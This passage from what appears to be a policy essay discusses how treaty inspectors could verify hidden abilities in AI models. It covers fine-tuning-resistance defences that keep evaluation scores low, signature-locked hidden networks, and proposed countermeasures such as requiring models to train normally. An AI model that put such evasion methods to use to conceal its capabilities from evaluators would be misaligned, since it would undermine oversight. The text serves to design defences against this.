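The two sides could disclose some things and keep others secret. Harack and colleagues recommend open infrastructure with secret test content, and Baker and colleagues consider mixing public and confidential methods. For fine-tuning, this would mean that both sides inspect the training software, which can be ordinary, while the inspectors keep their examples and learning rates private. The inspected state would submit a hash of its model before seeing the code, so that it could not adjust the model in response.

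Each inspection would still reveal something about the inspectors' methods, which the state could use to prepare its next model. Inspectors would therefore have to keep some methods in reserve.

The owner's right to refuse tests could let a cheating state veto any attack it expected to work. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors in nuclear non-proliferation may presume that an uncooperative party is hiding a violation, and that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation. Some refusals would be legitimate, though, such as refusing the camouflage test. A neutral panel could privately examine a disputed test and decide whether it was relevant to the limit. If the panel approved the test, refusing it again would count as a violation.

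### Returning with better methods

Under the draft superintelligence treaty, the technical body is expected to watch for new ways of getting more out of existing models, because a new prompting method could make an old AI perform much better on a critical test. Harack and colleagues consider requiring states to accept future evaluations of the algorithms they submit. An agreement could do the same for weights by storing an encrypted copy of each model for inspectors to test again.

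This could make cheating much riskier. Suppose the first inspection has a 40% chance of finding a hidden ability, and each of five later inspections has a 20% chance of finding it if the earlier ones missed it. The total chance of detection rises to about 80%. That is slightly below the 83% needed to deter a state seeking a decisive military advantage in the earlier example, and the later discoveries might come after the state had used the model.

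The inspected state might refuse because a stored copy would be a target for thieves for as long as it existed. An honest state would also face a penalty if a new method raised an old model's score from 45 to 55. The agreement could require the state to withdraw the model without further punishment, but a cheating state would then risk losing only its secret advantage. It might be fairer to punish a state only if methods available at the first inspection could also have raised the score above the limit. This would protect honest states from later advances, but also a cheating state whose lock was too strong for the methods available at that inspection.

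### A rule that submitted models must train normally

SpecDef can make a model's training diverge without changing its answers, so a state could use it to keep an inspector's score low. Harack and colleagues note in a footnote that evaluators could not use fine-tuning to bring out the abilities of a model that resists it. Elsewhere they say that treaties can ban activities that make verification harder, as START did. This US-Soviet arms treaty required each side to broadcast flight data from its missile tests and generally forbade denying the other side access to it.

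Together, these two points suggest a rule that Harack and colleagues do not propose. A state would have to submit a model that trains normally. If the model diverged or collapsed under ordinary fine-tuning, the inspectors would report a failed inspection instead of a low score.

To apply the rule, inspectors could first fine-tune the model on harmless control tasks, including one close to the forbidden skill, such as diagnosing faults in the same simulated substations. For each training setting e, let C(e) be the improvement on the control task and D(e) the loss of general ability. The model would pass if at least one setting gave

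C(e) ≥ c and D(e) ≤ d,

where the states had agreed on c and d in advance. Inspectors would then use the settings that worked to train the model on the forbidden task, and would check its general ability again. They need this second check because SEAM allows harmless training and makes the model collapse only under harmful training. A score above the limit would still prove a breach, even if the model trained badly.

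Some models from honest owners would fail if the rule were too strict. Hossain and colleagues badly damaged an ordinary model with aggressive training settings, so a collapse under one setting is weak evidence of a defence. The owner should be allowed to supply settings that work, since it trained the model and should know how to train it again. Slow learning should not count as a failure either, because legitimate filtering of the training data can cause it.

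A state might also have installed a defence like SEAM to protect the public after releasing a model's weights. Harack and colleagues suggest that resistance to fine-tuning could make such releases safer. In that case, the agreement could have the state submit the version from before it added the defence. Inspectors would need to know that the released model really was made from this version. Scher and Thiergart describe a cryptographically secure audit trail that could show whether one model derives from another with only a few changes, and in 2024 they estimated that it was one to three years away.

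The state might still object that an unprotected copy would be more dangerous if someone stole it. If the developer had built in the safeguard throughout training, there might be no unprotected version to submit. An honest state would then have to remove the safeguard or train another model, so the rule would discourage some defences useful against ordinary misuse.

A failed inspection also needs consequences, or a cheating state could keep submitting models that won't train. Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings, from requests for clarification and more intrusive checks to temporary shutdowns and partial penalties. A first failure could lead to a request for working settings or an earlier version of the model, and a second could lead to a ban on using the model until it passed.

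The rule would not catch a lock that doesn't interfere with ordinary training. A model with a strong network hidden behind a signature check could learn every control task normally, keep its general ability and still score poorly on the forbidden task. Inspectors could find the hidden network only if they were allowed to read and edit the weights.
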